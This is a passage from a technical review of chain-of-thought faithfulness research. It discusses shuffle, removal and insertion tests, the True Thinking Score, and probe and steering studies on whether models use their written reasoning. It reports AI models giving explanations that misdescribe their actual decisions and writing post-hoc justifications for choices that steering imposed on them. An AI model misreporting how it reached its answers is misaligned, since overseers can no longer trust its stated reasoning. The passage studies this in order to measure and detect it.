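| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 55.9% → 46.3% | 58.1% → 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 71.2% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 61.0% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

On the competition maths problems, no model lost more than 0.4 points when the lines were shuffled. Two of the three, OLMo and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0% when they answered without a chain, so neither recomputation nor a remembered answer can explain their results. They needed something in the chain, but not the order of its lines. This is direct evidence against treating low shuffle sensitivity as a sign that a model ignores its chain.

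The paper's summary claims a loss of less than half a point in all three subjects, but on code the losses range from 2.5 to 9.6 points. Order may matter more for code because a chain can contain a draft of the program, and shuffling a program's lines usually breaks it. The maths results come from ten chains for each of 30 problems, with a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so they can't rule out a small effect.

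Copying could still explain the maths result, since a model can find a stated answer anywhere in the chain. To test this, Chen and colleagues hid different parts of GPT-OSS-120B's AIME chains:

| What they hid | Original order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| The answer | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| The question | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| The question and the answer | 63.7% | 65.7% |
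| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| All letters and the answer | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| All letters and the question | 92.8% | 54.0% |
| All letters, the question and the answer | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| All digits, including the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hiding the answer lowered the score by 18 points, but shuffling the remaining lines lowered it by only two more. The model scored 65.7% with the lines shuffled and both the question and the answer hidden. It must have worked out many of those answers from other numbers in the chain, because hiding all the digits reduced its score to zero. It may not have needed many steps, though, since it could get the answer from an unfinished sum wherever that sum appeared.

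Chen and colleagues conclude that order contributes almost nothing, but the rows with hidden letters don't fit that well. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 54.0% when the question and all letters were hidden, but made no clear difference when the letters were visible. The model can probably identify the result either from words such as "thus the answer is" or from a number's place at the end of the chain. If either clue is enough, accuracy should fall sharply only when both are removed. This is another case of overdetermination, and shuffling the lines without hiding the letters would not have revealed the role of order.

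They also shuffled the words of the whole chain. On AIME, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 89.7%, OLMo 77.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 62.2%. When they replaced the words with random ones drawn from the same chain's vocabulary, no model scored above 3.3%. A proof is impossible to follow with its words shuffled, so these models were probably recognising the answer rather than retracing the argument. If the program split words at spaces, an unspaced calculation such as "21+49=70" would also have stayed intact. Hiding the answer as well as shuffling the words would help distinguish these possibilities. On code, word shuffling reduced OLMo's score from 55.9% to 0.3%.

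A version of OLMo without instruction training scored 78.7% on AIME chains with shuffled lines, about the same as the finished model's 78.0%. Chen and colleagues infer that models learn from ordinary text to tolerate shuffled lines, before they are trained to reason. They suggest that models treat a chain as a roughly unordered set of constraints, but they call this speculative and say it needs evidence from inside the models. They also limit their claims to reading an answer from a finished chain, and note that the results on hidden content come mainly from mathematics.

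Tests of a model's confidence in shuffled chains give less clear results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, had models write ten solutions per question and used confidence scores to choose one. Shuffling the steps before scoring left Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 95.6% accuracy on MATH-500, but nearly every candidate was right, so the choice hardly mattered. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini rose from 21.7% to 27.8%. These results are weak evidence of how either model would have answered from a shuffled chain.

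### Shuffling the problem instead of the solution

Language models used to be quite sensitive to the order of the facts in a problem. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested them on logic problems built from rules such as "if A then B", where shuffling the rules doesn't change what follows from them. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo wrote a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof and 82.0% of the time when their order was unrelated to it. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 65.5%. The models tended to use the rules in the order given and to make up a fact when the next rule didn't yet apply.

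They also rearranged the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. That drop overstates the effect of an ordinary shuffle, because they searched for orders that made a model fail. In both experiments, the model had to write its own solution from the rearranged facts. Unlike the lines of a finished chain, those facts didn't include the intermediate results, so these studies fit the view that order matters mainly when a model is writing its reasoning.

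Later results are mixed. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 42.5% to 35.8% on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) also found that order had significant effects, though shuffling helped on one type of problem, perhaps by breaking up misleading groups of clauses. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

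Researchers draw opposite conclusions from order effects in these two kinds of test. *RiddleBench* treats QwQ's losses as a sign of brittle reasoning, on the grounds that a model that understood the whole puzzle wouldn't be affected by the order of its clues. Basu and Chakraborty treat the absence of such losses as a sign that a model isn't reasoning. Both could be right if order mattered for steps in a way that it doesn't for clues, but a finished step that states its own result is much like a clue.

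A model might also put shuffled steps back in order. If it can write before answering, it can reorder them in its output, and then the test measures how well it repairs a chain. If it has to answer at once, it must do any reordering internally. The steps often contain enough information for this, because "9 × 2" evidently belongs after the line that produces 9. Many chains also number their steps, and if the numbers are left in after shuffling, they show the original order. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that models can answer correctly whatever the order of a problem's rules while their internal states still reflect that order. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a model failed to register the order.

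### Rewarding sensitivity to order

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, use shuffling as a training signal. They consider deletion a poor measure of whether a model uses its chain, because it removes information as well as breaking the sequence. Their score compares the log-probability of the original answer given the chain $s$ with its average over $M$ shuffled versions $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$:

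$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. Unlike Basu and Chakraborty's count, this score also changes when the model's confidence falls but its answer stays the same.

They trained Google's small Gemma-3-4B model on logic puzzles and number games, giving correct solutions a higher reward if they had a higher score. The model then solved 46.8% of 500 unfamiliar problems, against 41.8% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. In a second evaluation on the same problem sets, the gap for a single attempt was smaller, at 45.8% against 44.2%. When a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right, the figures were 88.3% and 85.4%. The models differed more in how often they acknowledged planted hints. When a hint changed its answer, the model trained with the score acknowledged the hint 34.0%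 of the time, against 18.8% for the other model.

These gains suggest that order-sensitive chains can be useful, but the AIME results show that a model can also use order-insensitive ones. The score comes from a frozen copy of Gemma from before training, so it doesn't directly measure how the trained model reads its own chains. Higher sensitivity also had drawbacks. The trained model gave in to misleading suggestions more often, and on one set of unanswerable questions it declined to answer only 4.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its chain may also repeat a bad answer from the chain in its reply.

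### What a better shuffle test would need

Besides repeating the chain unshuffled, a shuffle test should make sure that the order really changes. Yu and colleagues skip chains with fewer than four steps and measure each new order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of steps:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs still in their original order, and $D$ is the number reversed. The original order scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. Swapping the first two of three steps reverses one pair and leaves two in order, which gives $\tau = 1/3$. They look for orders with a score of 0.3 or less, so they would normally reject that swap as too mild.

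The test should also remove step numbers and stated answers, and make the model answer immediately. It should track whether the answer to each problem changes, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In a related test from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adding irrelevant facts turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Chen and colleagues' AIME figures are also averages, so they could have hidden a few changes in each direction.

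Finally, the test needs some chains in which order determines the answer. One could replace finished calculations with instructions, such as "Start with 9. Double it. Add 4." The result is 22, or 26 if the last two steps are swapped. A model that follows the order will change its answer to 26 after the swap, and one that ignores it will answer 22 both times. If a model that follows the order here still gives the same answer to every arrangement of an ordinary chain, it is probably because the finished calculations don't need to be in order.

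## How far tests on answers alone can go

Even perfectly run removal, isolation and shuffle tests can fail to distinguish the two main accounts. Suppose a chain of thought about a bad film has five steps, each giving a different reason to answer "negative": slow pacing, a thin plot, wooden acting, flat jokes and an abrupt ending. Two simple models receive the chain but not the review.

The first model adds up the evidence, in line with the redundant-pathways account. It counts each criticism as −1 and each piece of praise as +1, and answers "negative" if the total is below zero. The second reacts to a single cue, in line with the cue-matching account. It answers "negative" as soon as it finds one criticism and ignores the rest. If $S$ is the set of steps in the prompt and $v_i$ is the value of step $i$, the models answer "negative" when

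$$\text{adding: } \sum_{i\in S} v_i < 0 \qquad\qquad \text{single cue: } v_i=-1 \text{ for at least one } i\in S$$

Since all five steps are criticisms, any prompt with at least one step meets both conditions. There are 31 such sets of steps, or 325 different prompts if every order counts separately. Both models answer "negative" to all of them, so each has a necessity of 0%, a sufficiency of 100% and a shuffle sensitivity of 0%. GPT-5.4's scores on film reviews were almost the same.

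Measuring confidence as well as answers helps a little. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that counting only changed answers includes a shift from 49% to 51% but misses one from 1% to 49%. Suppose each criticism multiplies the adding model's odds of "negative" by five. Its confidence is then 83% with one step, 96% with two and almost 100% with five, while the single-cue model's confidence stays the same. But a single-cue model that misses each cue a fifth of the time, and guesses if it misses them all, would answer "negative" in 90% of cases with one step and 98% with two. Rising confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model adds up the criticisms.

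### What mutual information leaves out

Basu and Chakraborty base their idea of an informationally necessary step on conditional mutual information. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a step $s_i$, with $s_{\setminus i}$ standing for all the other steps, this is

$$I(s_i;\,y \mid x, s_{\setminus i}) = H(y \mid x, s_{\setminus i}) - H(y \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

$H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the other steps, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when $s_i$ is also given. The other steps already determine the answer, as in the duck-egg chain, so the measure is zero for all five criticisms, whichever of the two models reads the chain.

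In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) divide the information that two sources carry about an answer into a part unique to each source, a redundant part that both carry, and a synergistic part that only the combination provides. Conditional mutual information includes a step's unique and synergistic parts but not the redundant part.

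For example, suppose half of all reviews lead to five criticisms and half to five pieces of praise. If the review is unknown, any one step carries one bit of information about the verdict, but the other four carry the same bit, so the conditional measure is zero. The decomposition describes the chain better because it counts that bit as redundant, but it gives the same result for the adding model and the single-cue model. Halder and colleagues estimate the quantities from numerical representations of the text, so their method shows what the steps contain rather than how a model uses them.

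The conditional measure can also be zero for a step that a reader needs. The shorter solution to the duck-egg problem is $16-3-4=9$ and then $9\times2=18$. The problem and the first line determine the second line, so it adds no information, but a reader that can't multiply needs it to get 18. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves more generally that a step's conditional mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the step given the earlier ones. A predictable step therefore always scores low, even if the reader couldn't work it out alone.

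Basu and Chakraborty treat a changed answer after removing a step as evidence that the step's conditional mutual information is above zero, which doesn't follow in this example. Their use of temperature zero makes the problem worse, because the question then fully determines both the chain and the answer, so every step of every model has a conditional mutual information of zero. Deleting a step creates a prompt that would never have come up otherwise, and the result can't estimate a quantity defined only over the chains the model writes.

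### Removing several steps at once

Joint removal can reveal a dependence that removing single steps misses. In the duck-egg chain with both solutions, steps 1 and 2 form one solution and steps 3, 4 and 5 form the other. Steps 2 and 5 each state the result, 18. With the question withheld, three simple readers would lose the answer in the following cases:

| Reader | 1 step removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
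|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a complete solution | 0 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Copies a stated result | 0 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Knows the answer already | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

All three readers give the same answer when only one step is missing. When two are missing, the reader that needs a complete solution fails if each solution has lost a step. The copying reader fails only if the missing steps are 2 and 5. The third reader still answers 18, because it recognises a familiar problem from whatever lines are left and remembers the answer.

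Withholding the question limits recomputation and makes gaps in the chain harder to fill. A reader that can supply one missing step can still reach the answer after any two or three steps are removed from this chain, because at least one solution will be missing at most one step. Its answers would match those of the reader that knew the answer until four steps were removed.

But withholding the question changes the task, because the test then measures what the model can get from the chain alone. It also leaves some of the other evidence in place, since a chain that begins "the reviewer calls the film slow" repeats part of the review.

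Removing steps together would be practical for the short chains in Basu and Chakraborty's study. A seven-step chain has 21 pairs, so testing them all would raise the number of probes from 17 to 38. But DeepSeek-R1's 86-step answer about the domain of a logarithm has 3,655 pairs, and removing most of these pairs would leave many copies of the important steps in place. For chains this long, researchers would have to group steps by the result they support and remove whole groups.

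Another approach is to replace a step and let a model write the rest again. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does this several times per step, and requires each new continuation to differ in meaning from the original. With $k$ continuations, it estimates the step's probability of being necessary and sufficient as

$$\text{PNS} \approx 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}V_j$$

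where $V_j$ is a validation model's score for continuation $j$. Dropping steps with low values shortened Qwen-2.5's chains on GSM8K from 8.1 steps to 2.0. This is useful for finding steps that a model can replace. But a capable model can nearly always find another way to count the duck-egg money, so a low value doesn't show that it ignored the original step.

### Adding steps that disagree

Inserting contradictory steps does distinguish the two film-review models. If someone inserts praise alongside the five criticisms, the adding model stops answering "negative" at the fifth piece of praise, when the total reaches zero. The single-cue model never changes its answer, because the review still contains a criticism. Another single-cue model, which follows the last remark, would switch after one piece of praise at the end but not if the praise came first.

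We therefore learn more by measuring how many contradictory steps a model tolerates, and whether their position matters, than by deleting agreeing ones. This still doesn't show much reasoning, because a program that counts kind and unkind words would behave like the adding model. A test for more than counting needs steps that change each other's meaning. For instance, a chain might contain "the acting is superb" and "the reviewer means the remark about acting sarcastically". A model that combines these steps would answer "negative", while one that scores each step separately would probably answer "positive".

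These tests work best when the model is not shown the original review. If the review says "very, very slow" and an inserted step calls the film thrilling, a careful model should still answer from the review, but so would a model that ignores the steps, so the answer can't distinguish them. The same ambiguity affects arithmetic, as when GPT-OSS-120B kept its accuracy after Chen and colleagues planted wrong answers in its reasoning chains.

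Saffarini tried to reduce this ambiguity in the error-injection study by altering a step and then prompting the model for two answers, one that follows the altered reasoning and one worked out from scratch. A chain counts as decorative if the usual answer stays the same even though the model can repeat the altered reasoning on demand. This excludes cases where the model couldn't follow the edit, but not cases where it followed the edit, detected the error and disregarded it.

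The answers were faithful to the chain in 56.1% of 1,320 trials. The chain did not drive the answer in about a fifth of them, so roughly a quarter seem to fit neither description.

Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered chain contained an error. They found it in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. These low rates suggest that models rarely keep their answer because they noticed the mistake, but the evidence is weak because apparent detection depends heavily on the chain's format. It rose above 95% for chains in a fixed "Step 1, Step 2" template, which Saffarini attributes to the models matching text instead of checking the reasoning. The low rates are also surprising for models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which can check a sum. Some of the altered chains only had a step missing, which is hard to notice, but that can't explain rates this close to zero.

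### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues designed their True Thinking Score, first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, to detect steps that the usual removal test misses. It is meant to cover both AND and OR arrangements. In one of their examples, a model must find the distance between two centres of a triangle. It needs the triangle's two radii and a formula that connects them, so those steps form an AND. A later check with coordinates gives the same distance by another method, so it forms an OR with the earlier steps.

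The score alters each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. If $C$ is the earlier steps, $s$ the step, $y^*$ the model's final answer, and a prime marks an altered version, then

$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference is meant to find AND steps and the second to find OR steps. The question stays in the prompt, the chain stops after $s$, and the words "The final result is" make the model answer at once. To alter a step, a program raises or lowers its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or deletes the step if it has no numbers. In the earlier steps, it changes only numbers. The score uses probabilities, so it can reflect a drop in the model's confidence even when the answer stays the same.

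Most scores were low. On AIME competition problems, steps from a small distilled reasoning model based on Qwen-2.5 scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues treat steps below 0.005 as decorative, meaning they have almost no influence. Over 30% of the steps that Moonshot's much larger Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems scored that low. Zhao, Sun and colleagues report in their summary on the forum LessWrong that about 12% of the Qwen model's self-verification steps also scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from Nvidia's small Nemotron.

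Low scores can have other causes, however. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to $\cot x$ and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. Zhao and colleagues interpret the check as decorative. But the original expression was still in the prompt, and a model that can simplify it without writing anything would also show almost no change in either case. The model might also detect the error in an altered equation and not use it. Measuring its confidence with no chain at all would show how much of the answer came from the question.

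### Whether the second term rescues redundant steps

The second term should give credit to a step that could support the answer by itself if the earlier reasoning failed. It does this for some steps but not for a second solution with several parts. Suppose two simple readers go through the duck-egg chain and are either certain of 18 or give it no probability. Neither can calculate from the question:

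| Step | Score, needs a complete solution | Score, copies a stated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. $16-3-4=9$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2. $9\times2=18$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3. $16\times2=32$ | 0 | 0 |
| 4. $7\times2=14$ | 0 | 0 |
| 5. $32-14=18$ | 0 | 0.5 |

For the reader that needs a complete solution, the whole second solution scores zero. Altering step 5 has no effect while the first solution is intact. When the program alters the earlier steps to remove the first solution, it also alters steps 3 and 4, which step 5 needs, so the second solution is already broken and altering step 5 still has no effect.

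The copying reader scores higher even though it reasons less. If the program alters everything before step 5, step 5 still states the answer, so the second term is 1. The score therefore credits a redundant step that states the result, but can miss a step in a separate line of reasoning. Altering steps 1 and 2 while leaving 3 and 4 intact would solve the problem here, because step 5 would then determine whether the reader got 18. For a real chain, we would first have to work out which steps belong to which solution.

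In a text without numbers, a step can even score higher for a model that matches a single cue than for one that weighs everything. For a set of common-sense questions, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite steps as plausible but false statements. If GPT-5 rewrote the first four criticisms in the film example as praise, the adding model would answer "positive" with or without the fifth criticism. The original single-cue model would answer "negative" only if the fifth was there. The fifth step would therefore score 0 for the adding model and 0.5 for the single-cue model.

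Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score is approximate, mainly suits mathematics, and may miss some causal pathways. A high score is good evidence that a step influenced the answer in at least one of the two conditions. A low score is less informative, so the 30% for Kimi-K2.6 shouldn't count as a measured share of false reasoning.

They also used the score to shorten chains by about half and trained models on the shortened chains. The models reasoned more efficiently without performing worse. This shows that the deleted text wasn't needed for training, but the original model may still have used it. Zhao and colleagues themselves raise this objection to other pruning methods.

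### Self-consistency or faithfulness

All these tests compare one set of outputs with another. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs fit together (self-consistency), not whether an explanation reflects the process behind an answer (faithfulness). A model might produce its answer and its explanation through separate internal pathways that happen to agree, or use the same pathway for both and still contradict itself.

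Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave widely different results for the same models and data. This is a problem if the tests are meant to measure one property, but they could be detecting different properties that are all real. Parcalabescu and Frank also developed a measure that compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They describe it as a step closer to the model's internals, but still call it a measure of self-consistency. They doubt that looking inside a model would settle everything, because nobody has said how similar the pathways that produce the answer and the explanation must be for the explanation to count as faithful.

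Siegel and colleagues reply that tests on outputs can reveal something about how a model actually produces its answers. If changing an input changes the model's output, the answer depends on that input in that context, and researchers can then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They add that internal tests aren't necessarily more reliable, since a method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal activity often picked up unrelated features.

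Their reply is convincing when the answer changes. Qwen3-0.6B answered $32 instead of $18 after losing its subtraction step, so the step mattered, whatever the model did internally. But the reply doesn't help much when the answer stays the same, as it usually does for GPT-5.4 and most other general-purpose models, because the step may still have played a part.

Siegel and colleagues also distinguish two questions: whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and whether that reasoning correctly describes the factors behind the answer. Removing steps mainly helps answer the first. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies most strongly to the second, because an answer can depend on a chain that misdescribes how the model uses it. For example, the single-cue model depends on its five criticisms, but a chain that says "taking all these points together" would be misleading.

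Even a changed answer doesn't show exactly how much the model used the edited step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. On lookup problems with invented names, editing a step gave the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching the same steps did so in 76.9%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model uses its steps. However, patching the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so some of the gap may come from the limits of patching.

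### Predicting what a model will do next

More recent work has tried to make tests on outputs more useful instead of settling what to call them. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It accepts that tests of written reasoning can count as self-consistency tests and proposes using them as training goals.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Siegel is one of the authors. Other models first saw a question and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

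$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is one third. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and income. The conclusion also held when the predictors saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

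An explanation could help a predictor without describing the model's real process, for example by giving a sensible rule that most models follow. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is some evidence that they contain information specific to that model, but most of the benefit remained after the swap. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. For instance, GPT-5.2's explanation in a traffic dilemma was that it would avoid active measures, but when the pedestrians' sexes were reversed, its answer was to swerve.

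Predicting verdicts on new reviews can distinguish the two film-review models, which removal and shuffling can't do. The descriptions "I weigh all the remarks" and "one criticism is enough" imply different verdicts on a review with one criticism and three pieces of praise. An observer who has the right description will predict the model's verdict on that review correctly.

### Two claims about the limits of behaviour

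The film example proves that the three usual tests can't always decide between the accounts, because its two models are different but give identical results on all three. Another test on answers can still decide in this case, since adding five pieces of praise separates the two models.

A model that stored a table of every test prompt and its expected reply could pass any fixed list of tests, and someone could defend the stronger claim on that basis. This explanation becomes implausible when the tester keeps drawing new problems. There are about 656 billion ways to choose four three-digit numbers for a word problem, so a model that solves nearly every problem in a random sample is almost certainly calculating, though it might do so without using its written steps.

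Some pairs of processes give the same answer to every possible prompt. Suppose one model answers from its chain but also calculates the result silently, and uses the silent result if the two disagree. A second model always uses the silent result. Deleting, altering or adding steps in the chain can never distinguish the models by their answers, because the first model's answer always matches its silent result. They still work differently, because the first model takes its answer from the chain when the chain and the silent result agree.

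*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) draws a similar distinction between two causal structures in which a model writes the same step. In one, the computation behind the step influences the answer, while in the other, the answer depends mainly on information the model already had. Editing the text can distinguish many such cases, but telling a model that reads its steps from one that would always have given the same answer without them requires evidence from inside the model.

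## Internal evidence on whether written steps are used

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state, and the model uses the last layer's list to choose the next token. In an open model, researchers can read and change these numbers. Reading them can show that information about a step or an answer is present, but researchers have to change them to learn whether that information affects the answer. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can do either with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

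### Attention to the steps

In each layer, a token takes in information from earlier tokens, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much of the final answer token's attention went to the written steps rather than to the question. They used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 50 examples per task. They expected attention to the steps to fall more between early and late layers when the steps were decorative.

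| Model and task | Step necessity | Fall in attention | Early layers → late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 55% | 20% | 0.39 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SST-2 | 8% | 25% | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, medical questions | 3% | 33% | 0.46 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, SST-2 | 15% | 35% | 0.47 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 5% | 23% | 0.44 → 0.34 |

The smaller model's results fit the expectation, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it keeps more attention on its chain when it needs the steps. But its late-layer attention is 0.31 on all three tasks. Attention falls by different amounts only because it starts at different levels, and it starts lowest on the task with the highest necessity.

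Qwen3-8B's results show the opposite pattern, because attention dropped more on the task with higher necessity. Basu and Chakraborty describe this model as taking shortcuts "less aggressively" in arithmetic than in sentiment, but they report lower necessity for arithmetic (5%) than for sentiment (15%), which implies the opposite. Across all five rows, the correlation between necessity and the drop in attention is about −0.5. Without the first row it is about +0.4, so the claimed pattern depends on one model doing one task.

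Attention is also a weak measure of whether a model uses a written step. The weights show where a token gets information, but not whether that information changes the output. They can also miss steps the model did use. In the duck-egg chain, the answer token might attend only to $9\times2=18$, although the model needed the earlier subtraction to write that line. Attention to the steps is hard to compare across tasks, because a long medical question draws more attention away from them than a three-word film review does.

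In the sixteen-model version of the paper, Basu and Chakraborty add a control that repeats the measurement with the sentences of the chain shuffled. The difference between the two falls is supposed to separate attention to meaning from attention due to position. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, the difference is 0 points, even though this is the task with 55% necessity. Either the control doesn't detect use of the steps, or the necessity score doesn't measure it. The first is easy to believe, because a model that uses its steps as an unordered set would treat both versions alike.

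### Reading a provisional answer from a middle layer

The logit lens applies the model's final output calculation to the hidden state of an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Basu and Chakraborty recorded the first layer at which the answer was among the ten most favoured tokens. On GSM8K, this was layer 4 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B and layer 27 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

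The smaller model had a necessity of 55%, against 5% for the larger one. The smaller model's figure should have been the lower of the two if an early answer meant that a model could do without its steps. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that the smaller model has stored the answer but is still influenced by the text of its chain. A stored answer would be surprising in such a small model on problems it struggles with.

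A simpler explanation is that the layer represents only "a number comes next." Qwen models split numbers into single digits, and a list of ten tokens has room for all ten, so such a layer could put the correct first digit on the list without any calculation. A stricter test would require the correct digit to rank first and would also check the later digits.

Even that test would only show a correlation, because the lens leaves the model's processing unchanged.

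### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The probes used the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, from just before the first token of reasoning.

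They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The decision the probe predicted at the start matched the one it predicted at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the first prediction may have been wrong.

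To test for causation, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. They computed the average difference between the states that preceded tool calls and those that didn't, then added or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test set and direction. Adding a comparable list from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

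In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. Under steering, its reasoning ends with the conclusion that it should set the volume to 100.

This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, and that a model can write a justification for a choice imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that the choice was fixed before the reasoning, because the steering continued while the model wrote. On one test set, steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched on and 29% with it off. This difference suggests that the reasoning influenced the decision, although the steering may have been more effective simply because it was applied to more tokens.

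### Predictable answers that the chain can still change

Tool calls are a special kind of decision, so a study of question answering is closer to the step tests. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models tuned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions, and the probes read the last token before the chain of thought. The table covers two of the four tasks: spotting anachronisms in statements about history, and deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

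| Model | Accuracy gain from chain, anachronisms | Probe AUC, anachronisms | Accuracy gain from chain, logic | Probe AUC, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.1 | 0.997 | −0.2 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.4 | 0.999 | +24.2 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −10.4 | 0.988 | +3.4 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0 | 0.996 | +10.8 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +11.8 | 1.000 | +10.2 | 0.778 |

Cox and colleagues found that the probes did worst on logic, where chains helped most overall, and infer that the models work out those answers while writing. The comparison between tasks supports this, but the comparison between models on the logic task doesn't. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain, yet its answers were the easiest to predict beforehand. A probe can use any early sign of the correct answer, and a more accurate model's final answers will match those signs more often. The probe can therefore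 have a high AUC even if the model hasn't settled on an answer.

Results for Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms support the same point. Unless the accuracy gap came from unreadable replies, the model's answers with and without a chain must have differed on at least 11.8% of the questions. Yet before the model wrote a chain, the probe ranked the answers it would give afterward almost perfectly. So for some questions, the hidden state predicted an answer that the model would not have given if asked immediately.

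Written reasoning can still change an answer that is predictable in advance. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chains with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model.

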